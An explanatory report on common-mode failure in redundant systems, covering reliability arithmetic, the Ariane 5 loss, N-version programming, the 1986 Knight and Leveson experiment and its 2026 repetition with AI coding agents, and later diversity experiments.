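# Common-mode failure: why diverse designs do not fail independently

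## Redundancy, diversity and the assumption of independence

In a common-mode failure, several parts of a system that are meant to back each other up fail together, in the same way, from a single cause. Such failures limit how much engineers gain by duplicating equipment. The usual defence is to give the duplicates different designs, on the reasoning that they will then have different weaknesses. Builders of aircraft controls, railway signals and nuclear reactors all rely on this defence to some degree.

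Suppose a machine must stop when an operator tells it to. A single device could detect the command, but it might fail when needed, so the designers fit three *shutdown sensors*, which are devices or programs that detect the stop command and report it to the system that has to stop. One is a push-button on a relay, another is a program that reads messages from a network, and the third is a program that recognises the spoken word "stop". Each sensor is a *channel*, one of several parallel means of doing the same job. *Redundancy* means having more channels than the job needs. *Design diversity* means making the channels different in design so that they do not share the same defects.

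A *demand* occurs each time the operator gives the command. A *fault* is a defect in a design, program or component, and it may lie dormant. Suppose the network program discards any message above a certain length. Most stop messages are short, so the fault could remain dormant for years. When someone sends a long one and the program does not report it, that event is a *failure*. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA, the international nuclear energy agency, uses "failure" more broadly, counting a component as failed from the moment it cannot work, whether or not anyone needs it at the time.

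The network program is entirely predictable, since the same long message makes it fail every time. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) justifies giving such a program a probability of failure on the grounds that nobody knows which demand will come next. Of all the demands that could arise, those the program handles wrongly form its failure set. Its *probability of failure on demand* is the sum of the probabilities of all the demands in that set. If one stop message in a hundred is too long, the figure is 0.01. If the program is moved to an office where people write longer messages, the figure rises, although the code is unchanged.

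Two programs fail together exactly when a demand falls in both of their failure sets, so the quantity that matters most in common-mode failure is how much those sets overlap.

### The arithmetic of redundant channels

Suppose each sensor has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. In a *one-out-of-two* arrangement, the machine stops if at least one of two sensors reports the command, so it keeps running only if both miss it. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. For a *one-out-of-three* arrangement it is 0.000001, so each extra sensor makes a missed command a hundred times rarer.

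The drawback of letting any single sensor stop the machine is that any of them can stop it by mistake, so three sensors cause about three times as many false alarms as one. Designers who cannot tolerate that use *two-out-of-three*, in which the machine stops when at least two sensors signal a stop. This arrangement misses a command if exactly two sensors miss it, which can happen in three ways with probability p²(1 − p) each, or if all three do, with probability p³. The total is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small. For p = 0.01 that is roughly 0.0003, about three times the probability for one-out-of-two and less than a thirtieth of the probability for a single sensor.

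All of this rests on multiplying, and multiplying is a substantive claim about the world. What holds without any assumption is that

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

The sums above replace the last term with the second sensor's ordinary failure probability. This is valid only if the failures are *independent*, meaning that learning that one channel failed does not change the probability that another did. If the second sensor misses one in ten of the commands that the first misses, the pair fails with probability 0.001, ten times the claimed figure. If it misses all of them, the pair is no better than one sensor.

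Small departures from independence remove most of the benefit of redundancy. The right-hand column of the table below shows the effect if each sensor still has a failure probability of 0.01, but on one demand in 10,000 something disables all the sensors together, while their other failures stay independent.

| Arrangement | The machine runs on when | Independent failures | Shared cause on 1 demand in 10,000 |
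|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | it misses | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-out-of-two | both miss | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| One-out-of-three | all three miss | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three | at least two miss | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

Here the shared cause accounts for only one per cent of each sensor's failures, a fraction reliability engineers call the beta factor. Adding a third sensor in a one-out-of-three arrangement would cut the risk a hundredfold if the sensors failed independently, but with the shared cause it only halves the risk, and a fourth sensor would barely reduce it further.

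*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) measures departure from independence by dividing the actual rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. A ratio of 1 means independence. If each channel has a failure rate of 0.01, the ratio can be as high as 100, and at 0.001 it can be as high as 1,000. Multiplying the channels' failure rates can therefore be wrong by a larger factor when the channels are more reliable.

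### Teams, designs and failures

Engineers call teams, designs and failures "independent", and it is easy to confuse these meanings when arguing for diversity. Independent teams work apart and do not communicate. Independent designs differ in their code, components or principles of operation. Independent failures satisfy the probability condition just given, which the arithmetic requires. Independent teams and independent designs do not guarantee that this condition holds. Littlewood and colleagues complain of the "profligate way" in which writers on diversity use the word "independent", and point out that only statistical independence has a formal definition.

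The informal argument for design diversity is that people who work differently produce different programs, and that different programs fail on different demands. Both steps are plausible, but either can be wrong.

Teams that never meet can still produce similar designs. They usually work from one specification, and when one team finds an error in it, the project managers send the correction to every team, so the teams communicate indirectly. People also tend to make the same mistakes on hard intellectual problems, such as mishandling boundary cases, even when they work alone. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave this as their initial reason for doubting independence.

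Different designs can still fail on the same demands. Suppose the speech program in the shutdown example has no length limit but gives up when an utterance lasts too long. Its fault has nothing in common with the one in the network program, yet an operator who reads out and types the same long emergency message will defeat both. Comparing the two programs' faults would not reveal this. Knight and Leveson argue in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that, because a voting arrangement compares outputs, the relevant question is whether failures coincide, and only a statistical test can answer it.

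Identical programs do not always fail together either. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose machines ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled processors. The machines survived 82% of the failures caused by software, because many of those failures needed a particular internal state that the two copies did not reach at the same moment.

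Diverse channels can fail together less often than multiplying their failure probabilities predicts, if the conditions that defeat one channel are ones in which another is especially strong. Fog blinds a camera but does not affect a push-button, while a thick glove may make the button hard to press. Designers pursue this effect through *forced diversity*, which means requiring different methods, technologies or measured quantities instead of only keeping the teams apart. The IAEA's example of diversity in function is a reactor that shuts down on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit. The agency defines diversity by its purpose, to "reduce the possibility of common cause failure", which is much weaker than guaranteeing independence.

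### Failing together

A *coincident failure* occurs when two sensors miss the same demand, whatever the reason. Independent sensors sometimes do this by chance. If each has a 0.01 probability of missing a demand, both should miss about one in 10,000, so a single coincident failure does not disprove independence. A rate of coincident failures above that is evidence against it.

A *common-cause failure* is a coincident failure with a single shared cause. The IAEA's list of possible causes includes design and manufacturing deficiencies, maintenance errors, natural events and one failure cascading into another. A common-cause failure is also a *common-mode failure* if the channels fail in the same way. If a flood shorts the push-button so that it signals "stop" continuously, and disables the microphone so that it signals nothing, the failure is common-cause but not common-mode.

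Older texts treat "common-mode failure" and "common-cause failure" as interchangeable. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards, distinguishes them differently from the IAEA. In Electropedia, its online vocabulary, the entry *common mode failures* (2024) requires only that different items fail in the same mode, and their causes may differ. The entry *common cause failures* (2015) requires that the failures result from a single cause and that people would otherwise have considered them independent. This report uses the IAEA's definitions.

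The difference between failure modes matters less for a shutdown sensor than it does elsewhere. When channels that compute a number fail in different modes, they produce different wrong answers, and comparing them can expose the failures. A shutdown sensor's report has only two values, so any two sensors that miss a command give the same wrong report, which is also the report they give when there is no command.

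### Identical copies: the loss of Ariane 5

Redundancy without diversity protects least against design faults, because copying a component copies its faults. On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other was on standby for the main computer to switch to.

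The units ran a routine for aligning their sensors before launch. It served no purpose after liftoff, but a requirement from the earlier Ariane 4 kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight. One of its results depended on horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 gained much faster than Ariane 4. This result, a 64-bit number, became too large to convert to a 16-bit integer, and the code did not guard the conversion. The specification required the processor to shut down on any such error. The stand-by unit shut down first, and the active unit followed for the same reason within one data cycle of 72 milliseconds. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

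The probability that the second unit would fail, given that the first had, was practically 1. The board traced the design to a habit in the Ariane programme of guarding only against random hardware failure. Switching to the spare makes sense when a unit stops because a part has worn out. Here neither unit had a hardware fault, and the shutdown rule turned off both.

A second, separately written program might have saved the rocket if its programmers had stored the number in a larger format. But they would have received the same specification, which told the units to shut down on any error and, by agreement among the project partners, left out Ariane 5's trajectory.

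### N-version programming and its conjecture

Hardware engineers had long triplicated components and taken a majority vote of their outputs. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Liming Chen applied this approach to programs in 1977 and 1978 under the name *N-version programming*. N teams separately write the same program from one specification, all N versions run on every input, and a voter takes the majority output. The idea is much older. Littlewood and colleagues note that Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend giving one calculation to two computers, by which he meant two people.

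Avizienis called the idea behind the method a "fundamental conjecture". In his 1985 wording, quoted by Knight and Leveson, "the independence of programming efforts will assure a low probability" that leftover design faults cause similar errors at the same point in two or more versions. Here it is the teams that are independent, and Avizienis claimed only that similar errors will be rare. In another 1985 paper, the same group went further and used only an "i.e." to get from different designs to statistically independent failures. They wrote that the versions are "not likely to contain the same errors", i.e., "errors in their results are uncorrelated".

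Bishop distinguishes the claim that separate development produces different faults, and so makes coincident failures less likely, from what he calls the much stronger claim that the probability of two versions failing together is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Knight and Leveson objected that the weaker claim could not be tested because nobody had said how low a "low probability" was, whereas statistical independence is exact enough to be refuted.

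Practical proposals relied on the assumption that versions fail independently. Analysts took the failure probability of an N-version system to be roughly proportional to the N-th power of a single version's. Even with independent failures, this is too optimistic for a majority vote among three versions, which fails when two of them do, so the exponent is two. Avizienis suggested that combining versions which had skipped the usual verification and validation could cut costs while raising reliability. Others proposed testing a pair of programs by running them against each other on huge numbers of inputs and counting every agreement as correct. Knight and Leveson report, with evident alarm, a proposal to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

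By 1986, pairs of separately written programs were controlling the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway traffic around Gothenburg. On the aircraft, a large enough disagreement between the programs disconnected the system, and backup procedures took over. On the railway, it turned the signals red. Such designs catch any error that only one program makes, but they miss errors when both programs produce the same wrong answer.

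Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 separately written programs and rejected it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and counted 429 coincident failures, where independence predicted about 115. A designer also needs to know how far from independent the failures of diverse channels remain, because the degree of dependence can vary widely. If two sensors each miss a command with probability 0.01, both will miss it once in 10,000 demands if their failures are independent, and once in 100 if they always fail together. Any rate between these is worse than independence predicts but better than a single sensor.

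## The launch interceptor experiment of 1986 and its 2026 repetition

Knight and Leveson ran the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Two earlier groups had assumed independence and treated any answer two programs agreed on as correct, so they could not detect cases where both gave the same wrong answer. Other researchers had noticed errors shared by several versions, but their experiments could not support a statistical conclusion.

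### Twenty-seven programs and a million cases

Knight and Leveson needed a problem small enough for one student and realistic enough that someone might want to duplicate it in a real system, and they took one from an aerospace company. The program decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. It receives up to 100 points in a plane, which stand for radar echoes, and tests them against fifteen conditions. One condition, for example, depends on whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The program combines the results into a 15-by-15 table of yes-or-no values, reduces the table to a list of fifteen, and signals a launch only if all fifteen are true. The table, the list and the signal make 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 outputs.

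Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the programs as coursework. They were graduate students and final-year undergraduates, and all worked in Pascal from the same specification. The Research Triangle Institute had found ambiguities in an earlier version of the specification, which Knight and Leveson removed. The students could consult any book but could not discuss the project with one another, and they sent their questions by email. Each received fifteen worked examples for debugging and a function that compared real numbers to limited precision, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures.

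Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases before it entered the collection. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The test was fairly lenient. A program that fails on one case in a thousand has about an 82% chance of passing 200 random cases, and a program as unreliable as the worst in the collection would have about a one in seven chance.

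Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 programs on a million further random cases. The right answers came from a "gold" program supplied by the Research Triangle Institute, which had already tested it on several million cases. A program failed on a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's. This comparison would have missed an error common to the gold program and all 27 others, but finding one would only have increased the measured dependence. Each case represents an unusual radar event. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million cases correspond to about twenty years of service.

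The programs were good. Six never failed, and the other 21 failed between 2 and 9,656 times. All but four were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Most were more reliable than their programmers had estimated when Knight and Leveson asked them.

### The test of independence

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Exactly two failed on 551 of these, and eight failed on two of them. Knight and Leveson used the versions' individual failure rates to estimate how many joint failures chance would produce.

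Let p1 to p27 be those rates, each the number of failures divided by a million. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given case is

P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27).

The probability that exactly one version fails has a term for each version. For version i it is the probability that i fails and no other version does, which is P0 × pi / (1 − pi). Adding the terms gives

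P1 = P0 × [p1 / (1 − p1) + p2 / (1 − p2) + … + p27 / (1 − p27)].

The probability that two or more fail is what remains:

Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1.

If the versions failed independently, the published failure counts would give a probability of 0.981165 that no version fails on a given test case (P0) and 0.018708 that exactly one does (P1). That leaves a probability of 0.000127 that two or more fail together, or about 127 of the million cases.

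Luck could make the number somewhat larger or smaller. Under independence, the number K of coincident cases among n has a binomial distribution, which for large n is close to the normal bell curve. Its mean is n × Pmore and its standard deviation is √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore)), here about 11. The test statistic is the excess over the mean, counted in standard deviations:

z = (K − n × Pmore) / √(n × Pmore × (1 − Pmore)) = 100.51.

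A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Knight and Leveson published their z of 100.51 without the expected number of coincidences. Working backwards from z gives about 126, and *Reliability via N-version programming*, a June 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, recalculates the number as 127. The post also notes that the normal approximation is doubtful for probabilities this small, though with a gap this wide it makes no difference.

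The value of z depends on the number of test cases as well as the strength of the dependence, so the ratio of 1,255 to 126, about ten, is a better guide to how far the versions were from independence. That ratio is an average over very unequal pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of those cases. Version 20 failed on only 936 of the million cases, so about 0.3 shared failures would be expected by chance. Version 24 failed 260 times, never on the same case as a Virginia program, but this is unremarkable because only about one such coincidence would be expected by chance across all nine Virginia programs.

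### The faults behind the shared failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs. The number of faults in a program poorly predicted how often it failed. The version with seven faults failed 883 times, while the version that failed most often had only three faults. By their preliminary count, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Faults that only one programmer made were often slips. One student typed the index i instead of j in a call that passed the coordinates of three points. The program therefore used one point's x with another's y, yet it failed on only 1,297 of the million cases. The shared faults were more obscure, and the 1986 paper describes two of them.

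Several launch conditions require the program to compute two angles and compare them. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines instead. This is valid in exact arithmetic, because a larger angle between 0 and 180 degrees always has a smaller cosine. But the cosine hardly changes near zero. The cosines of 0 and 0.001 radians are 1 and 0.9999995, which a comparison of limited precision can treat as equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, yet Knight and Leveson report that it made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times, so programs can share a fault and still rarely fail together.

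Another condition depends on whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by taking one point as a vertex and measuring the angle between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times. The counts differed because the omission interacted with the different algorithms around it. The first program also failed on all 37 cases where the second did. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failures in common in a million cases.

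Knight and Leveson attribute the cosine fault to a weak grasp of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault to an incomplete analysis of cases. Neither fault came from the specification. Knight and Leveson also asked the students which parts of the problem they found hardest, and the answers were "surprisingly similar".

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later examined all the faults and found that logical errors that looked quite different also caused correlated failures, which makes prevention harder. Some special cases among the inputs were difficult in several parts of the solution at once. Brilliant and her co-authors concluded that minor differences in the way programmers work would do little to reduce such faults.

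*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) presents work by Knight and Paul Ammann that mapped some of the input regions where faults in the launch interceptor programs cause failure. They varied two input coordinates across a fine grid, held the others fixed and marked the points where the program gave a wrong answer. The marked regions were solid, with no correct answers inside the boundary, and they differed enormously in size. A grid spacing of 0.2 was enough to draw one of them, while another needed a spacing of 0.000001. Random cases will hit the large regions repeatedly but may never hit the small ones, so a test of a million cases measures the most frequent shared failures and may miss others.

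### The dispute over the process

The inventors of N-version programming, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), rejected the result. Avizienis (1990) writes in *Software Fault Tolerance*, originally a 1989 lecture, that the numbers measure only the quality of a "casual programming process" and of "classroom programmers". His former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph made similar criticisms. Knight and Leveson quote all four in their reply, and this account of Kelly, Lyu and Joseph's criticisms relies on the passages Knight and Leveson chose.

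The dispute was partly over what counts as N-version programming. The launch interceptor programs fit the original 1977 definition, which Avizienis repeats, but by 1990 he meant much more by the term. A coordinating team distributes the specification, answers questions in writing and keeps all the messages. Mandatory rules keep the programming teams apart to close every "fault leak", his term for a path by which one team's mistake could reach another, such as a casual conversation, a flawed manual or a faulty compiler. The specification also prescribes points at which the running versions compare results and a version that has gone wrong can recover. Knight and Leveson's experiment had no such points. Whether their absence produced the dependence between failures is a factual question, and the critics offered several reasons to think the experiment was unfair to the method.

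The UCLA group objected to the programmers and their working conditions. The 27 students had each worked alone on a class project during one academic quarter, whereas in the group's own latest study, of six versions of an automatic landing program, two-person teams had worked on full pay for twelve weeks of the summer. Knight and Leveson answered that those people were students too, and that they could not see why a salary, the season or two more weeks should make people's mistakes less alike. They suspected that student programs would vary more than professional ones and so fail together less. Neither side had data on this. The closest thing to evidence is that failures caused by the faults of one Irvine participant, who had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, correlated with those caused by the faults of a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

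Joseph also called the acceptance test of 200 cases "completely unacceptable" for life-critical software, and Kelly attributed the related faults to a lack of systematic testing. Knight and Leveson agreed that the procedure fell short of life-critical standards. They said that the students had tested their own programs, that the 200 cases were only meant to confirm that a program was fit to take part, and that a longer test would have removed the faults they wanted to study. They described the million cases as simulated use rather than testing, drawn from a profile that people at Boeing considered realistic. Their versions had an average failure rate of 0.0007, against 0.27 in an earlier experiment of Kelly's, although they admitted that Kelly's 100 test cases may have been deliberately hard.

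Kelly's objection assumes that testing removes shared faults as effectively as others, but the UCLA group's own figures suggest otherwise. The landing-program teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair. Later testing and inspection found 11 more, also including one identical pair, so identical faults made up a larger proportion of those that had survived acceptance. These numbers are tiny, but they fit what Knight and Leveson suspected in 1986, that compilers and testers catch random slips but miss misconceptions that several people share.

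Avizienis and Lyu argued that a six-page specification and a program of a few hundred lines leave little room for diversity, and contrasted them with the 64 pages and at least 1,250 lines of the landing program. But Avizienis himself requires a specification to state what a program must do and not how, and Knight and Leveson showed from the UCLA group's own reports that much of the 64 pages described how. Algorithms were "exactly specified", and the group had concluded afterwards that one part was "overspecified". The six-page specification named no algorithms, so if freedom of choice makes programs diverse, the students had more room for diversity. Both problems were small by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has at least 50,000 lines.

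Avizienis's complaint that the experimenters did not document their rules of isolation is only partly fair. The 1986 paper says that students were not to discuss the work with each other, that questions and answers went by electronic mail, and that corrections were sent to everyone. It does not describe a detailed record of messages like the one the UCLA process keeps for tracing leaks. But Virginia and Irvine are 3,000 miles apart, and Knight and Leveson report that all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, which conversation cannot explain. A common textbook might, but separate companies working from one specification would have the same textbooks.

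Joseph raised a subtler point about the definition of failure. A voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its versions make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, the voter finds no majority and the system can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot answer has failed, and that under Joseph's definition a program could become perfectly reliable by aborting every time. This reply overlooks systems that have a safe state to fall back on, as the Gothenburg railway did. Their data provide a better reply. When they repeated the voting separately on each of the 241 outputs, they got the same results. Each output, like a shutdown sensor's report, has only two values, so versions that get it wrong must give the same answer.

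Kelly cited the landing-program study as evidence that independence can hold if the development process is good enough. Knight and Leveson could find no test of independence in the published papers; the UCLA group had only counted identical faults. A NASA group that included Kelly later tested other programs for independence and also rejected it.

The critics could still be right that a stricter process reduces dependence, since the 1986 data do not rule it out. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied, and wrote that N-version programming might reach a required reliability with more versions. Later claims for the UCLA process were also restrained. In *Dependable Computing Depends on Structured Fault Tolerance* (1995), Avizienis lists eliminating "most perceivable causes" of related design faults as one of the process's aims, which is a much weaker goal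 than independence. His least successful criticism was that the word "experiment" misled readers by implying that others could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson had published their specification, and another group used it forty years later.

### The repetition with coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to AI coding agents. A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called a harness, that lets it write, run and correct code. The team used five harnesses and a total of 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, and asked each for a version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal, making 69 combinations. Every agent received the fifteen worked examples and the comparison function, as the students had, and no hint about algorithms.

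The acceptance test again had 200 cases, and 48 programs passed. Of the other 21 attempts, twelve did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers. According to Shape of Code, the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program. The 48 accepted programs then ran on a million random cases, and their outputs were checked against a reference program in Python. As in 1986, a program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

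In the 2026 repetition, 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. There were 429 coincident failures, against 115.36 expected if the programs had failed independently (z = 29.20). Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 versions failed at least once, but the 1986 table shows 21.

The agents' programs, pooled across languages, failed together on 429 cases, less than four times the 115 expected by chance. One bad program makes them look closer to independence than the students' programs were. It failed on 10,469 cases and should coincide with failures of the others about 85 times by chance, which accounts for most of the expected 115. The gap is far wider within a single language. The thirteen Pascal programs should have failed together on 2.7 cases by chance, but they did so on 419. The Python programs also failed together on 419 cases, as did the Rust programs.

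That repeated number comes from a single large cluster, which can be reconstructed from the published totals. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. With 21 failing programs, the only way to reach 121 is for sixteen to fail on one identical set of inputs, which accounts for 120 pairs, and for two others to match each other. The sixteen were eight programs in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal. Two worse programs failed on the same 419 inputs as the sixteen and on many more, so 18 of the 48 programs failed on those 419. The other ten coincidences belong to the separate pair. The paper does not describe this structure, but the reconstruction reproduces its totals for voting exactly.

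The eighteen had made a mistake in geometry. Conditions 9 and 14 test whether three chosen points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses all three, while the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they do not. The two circles are the same when no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees, so the faulty method often gives the right answer, and all of these programs had passed 200 random cases.

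Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in two conditions about angles, better than it fits the circle failures. For the angle conditions, the specification leaves open whether a program should compare the angle itself or a full turn minus the angle. The choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic but differ in borderline cases under limited precision, much as cosines and angles did in 1986. A program that departs from the reference in those cases is arguably still correct. But whether three points fit in a circle is a definite mathematical question, and the agents answered an easier one instead, as people did in 1986 when they forgot the 180-degree case.

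Changing the harness or the language did little to keep programs from failing on the same inputs. Among pairs of failing programs, 34 of 52 from the same harness failed on identical inputs, as did 87 of 158 from different harnesses and 81 of 146 in different languages. OpenAI's Codex stood out among the harnesses because none of its eleven programs that passed the acceptance test ever failed. Ron and colleagues list the models' overlapping training data among the possible reasons for the dependence. They had only one program from each combination, so they cannot tell how much the results would change on a second run.

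### What voting gained

Both data sets can be used to compare the average single program with the average two-out-of-three vote over every possible triple. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) made this comparison for the 1986 programs in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, and Ron and colleagues made it for theirs. The right-hand column below, which appears in neither paper, shows how the same triples would have performed if their members had failed independently. It is calculated from the published failure counts, using the rule that a triple then fails with a probability of about p1p2 + p1p3 + p2p3.

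| Failures per million cases | Average single program | Average two-out-of-three vote | The same vote if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, students | about 700 | about 37 | about 1 |
| 2026, coding agents | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

A vote among three student programs failed 19 times less often than one program, but about 34 times more often than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A vote among the agents' programs failed about a third as often as one program, and more than 400 times as often as it would have with independent failures.

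Much of the gain from voting comes from avoiding the risk of picking the worst program. When Littlewood and colleagues left out the worst 1986 version, the average number of failures fell from 698 to 354 for single programs but only from 37 to 32 for triples, so the advantage of voting shrank from 19-fold to 11-fold. As they kept removing the worst remaining version, the advantage dropped to 7-fold and then rose unevenly, at one point reaching 92-fold, though by then the averages rested on very few failures. They concluded that it is hard to predict whether better versions will gain more or less from voting. The gain shrinks further for the agents' programs. Without the one that failed 10,469 times, the average single program fails 173 times and the average triple about 123, so voting reduces failures by less than a third.

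The average also hides large differences between triples. Among the agents' programs, any triple with two or more members of the group of eighteen failed on all 419 shared inputs, and about 31% of triples were of this kind. Nearly all the others never failed (11,844 of the 17,296 triples). A triple's reliability therefore depended more on which programs it contained than on the product of three small failure probabilities, and the 200-case acceptance test could not show a buyer which kind of triple they had.

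Voting among more versions would have given better results on both sets of data. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 versions failed on any one case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been correct on all one million cases. On the 419 inputs where eighteen of the agents' programs failed, the other thirty were correct. Knight and Leveson had suggested using more versions as a remedy, though they doubted that many projects could afford even two or three complete versions of their software. Ron and colleagues could produce 48 working versions of a small program cheaply.

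## Other experiments with separately written programs

The student programs of 1986 and the agents' programs of 2026 solved the same small problem from the same six-page specification, so on their own they are weak evidence about software in general. Bishop suspects that this problem, the launch interceptor problem, is close to a worst case, because its outputs combine many yes-or-no conditions, which tends to make failures coincide. Other groups have used problems ranging from aircraft navigation to programming contests, and some took far more care over the specification and the way the teams worked. These groups measured shared failure ranging from about what chance would produce to many times that.

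### Twenty navigation programs for NASA

In 1985 NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored twenty versions of a navigation program, each written in Pascal over ten weeks by a pair of graduate students at one of four American universities. NASA chose several universities partly because it expected programmers with different backgrounds to make different mistakes. The program reads eight accelerometers mounted on the four triangular faces of a half-octahedron in an aircraft or spacecraft. It must identify which have failed and estimate the vehicle's acceleration from the rest. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the results.

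System testing found 61 distinct faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that fewer than 12% of them were correlated with one another, though shared faults appeared in as many as 14 of the programs. Most of the seven shared faults were trivial, and the two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

The programs then ran on 920,746 random cases, and *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) reports the failures. Seven versions never failed. In 53,933 cases exactly one version failed, and in 21,545 cases two or more failed, with as many as eight failing on the same case. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 2,700 joint failures.

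Two versions, one from UCLA and one from Illinois, account for more than 95% of all the failures. If they had failed independently, they would have failed together on about 2,400 cases, but they did so on more than 20,000. They shared one fault, which left a value unset after the program declared a system failure, but it never made both of them fail on the same input. Most of their joint failures must therefore come from a different fault in the UCLA program, a wrongly initialised variable, which caused failures on many of the inputs where the Illinois program also failed. Walker and Caglayan list 17 pairs of versions that failed together although their mistakes were unrelated, and attribute the correlated failures of 14 other pairs to related mistakes.

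The rarer failures overlapped even more strongly, relative to chance. In a group of seven versions of intermediate reliability, at least one failed on 726 cases, and on 368 of those a second failed too. Chance would produce about one such coincidence. Several of the faults behind these failures were in the search for bad sensors. The programs compare the four faces in pairs, making six comparisons, and a single bad face can spoil the three that involve it. Five of the twenty teams mishandled cases in which four comparisons failed. Walker and Caglayan write that the teams had generally assumed such situations would never occur, much as students in 1986 overlooked the 180-degree case.

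Using several universities did little to prevent this. Among the programs actually written, combinations that mixed programs from different universities were practically as reliable as combinations chosen without regard to university.

Published accounts disagree about how much voting reduced failures. Bishop reports that the average triple failed 4 times less often than a single version, while a table in Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics gives failure rates of 0.6% for single versions and 0.02% for triples, a factor of 30. For the twenty programs themselves, the factor calculated from the failure counts is 13. The average version failed on 0.53% of the cases, and the average two-out-of-three vote, over all 1,140 possible triples, failed on 0.041%. The table's rate for triples is about half that.

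The lower estimate probably describes a different set of triples. One can treat the twenty programs as a sample of everything that such teams might write, and estimate how the average triple from that population would perform. A triple may then contain two programs with the same fault even if only one of the twenty had it. Calculated this way, the gain falls to about 5, and more than a third of the triple's predicted failures occur on inputs where only one of the twenty programs actually failed. This figure is relevant to a buyer who commissions three new programs, whereas the 13 describes triples drawn from the programs NASA already had.

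The gain varied widely among the triples. Bishop notes that between 60% and 80% of them masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less. If the programs had failed independently, the average gain would have been about 115-fold.

### Faults in the requirements

In the NASA project the hard shared faults came from the specification, as they had in earlier experiments on nuclear reactor protection. In one at Karlsruhe, three teams each wrote a program to trip a reactor, or shut it down, when measurements pass a limit. Only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but these made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own errors but few of the specification faults. In ten cases, two of the three programs had the same fault.

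The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) is the clearest example of this pattern. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. The programmers were experienced and had good quality control, and the project found no design or coding faults when it ran the finished programs against one another. All seven remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Separate teams still helped, because they often resolved the ambiguities differently. Five of the faults were in only one program, where a vote would mask them, and the other two were each in two programs.

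A follow-up to PODS measured how strongly individual faults depend on one another. The researchers modified early versions of the programs so they could switch each fault on or off, and compared the joint failure rate of each pair of faults with the product of their separate rates. Some pairs caused failures together far more often than independence would predict and others far less, by margins well beyond chance. Bishop reports that most of the strongly dependent pairs came from known problems in the requirements.

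The strongly negative pairs had a simpler cause. Both programs computed the same yes-or-no output, but one program's fault could only produce a wrong "yes" and the other's only a wrong "no", so they could never be wrong together. Likewise, a shutdown sensor whose faults cause only false alarms can never miss a command at the same time as another sensor.

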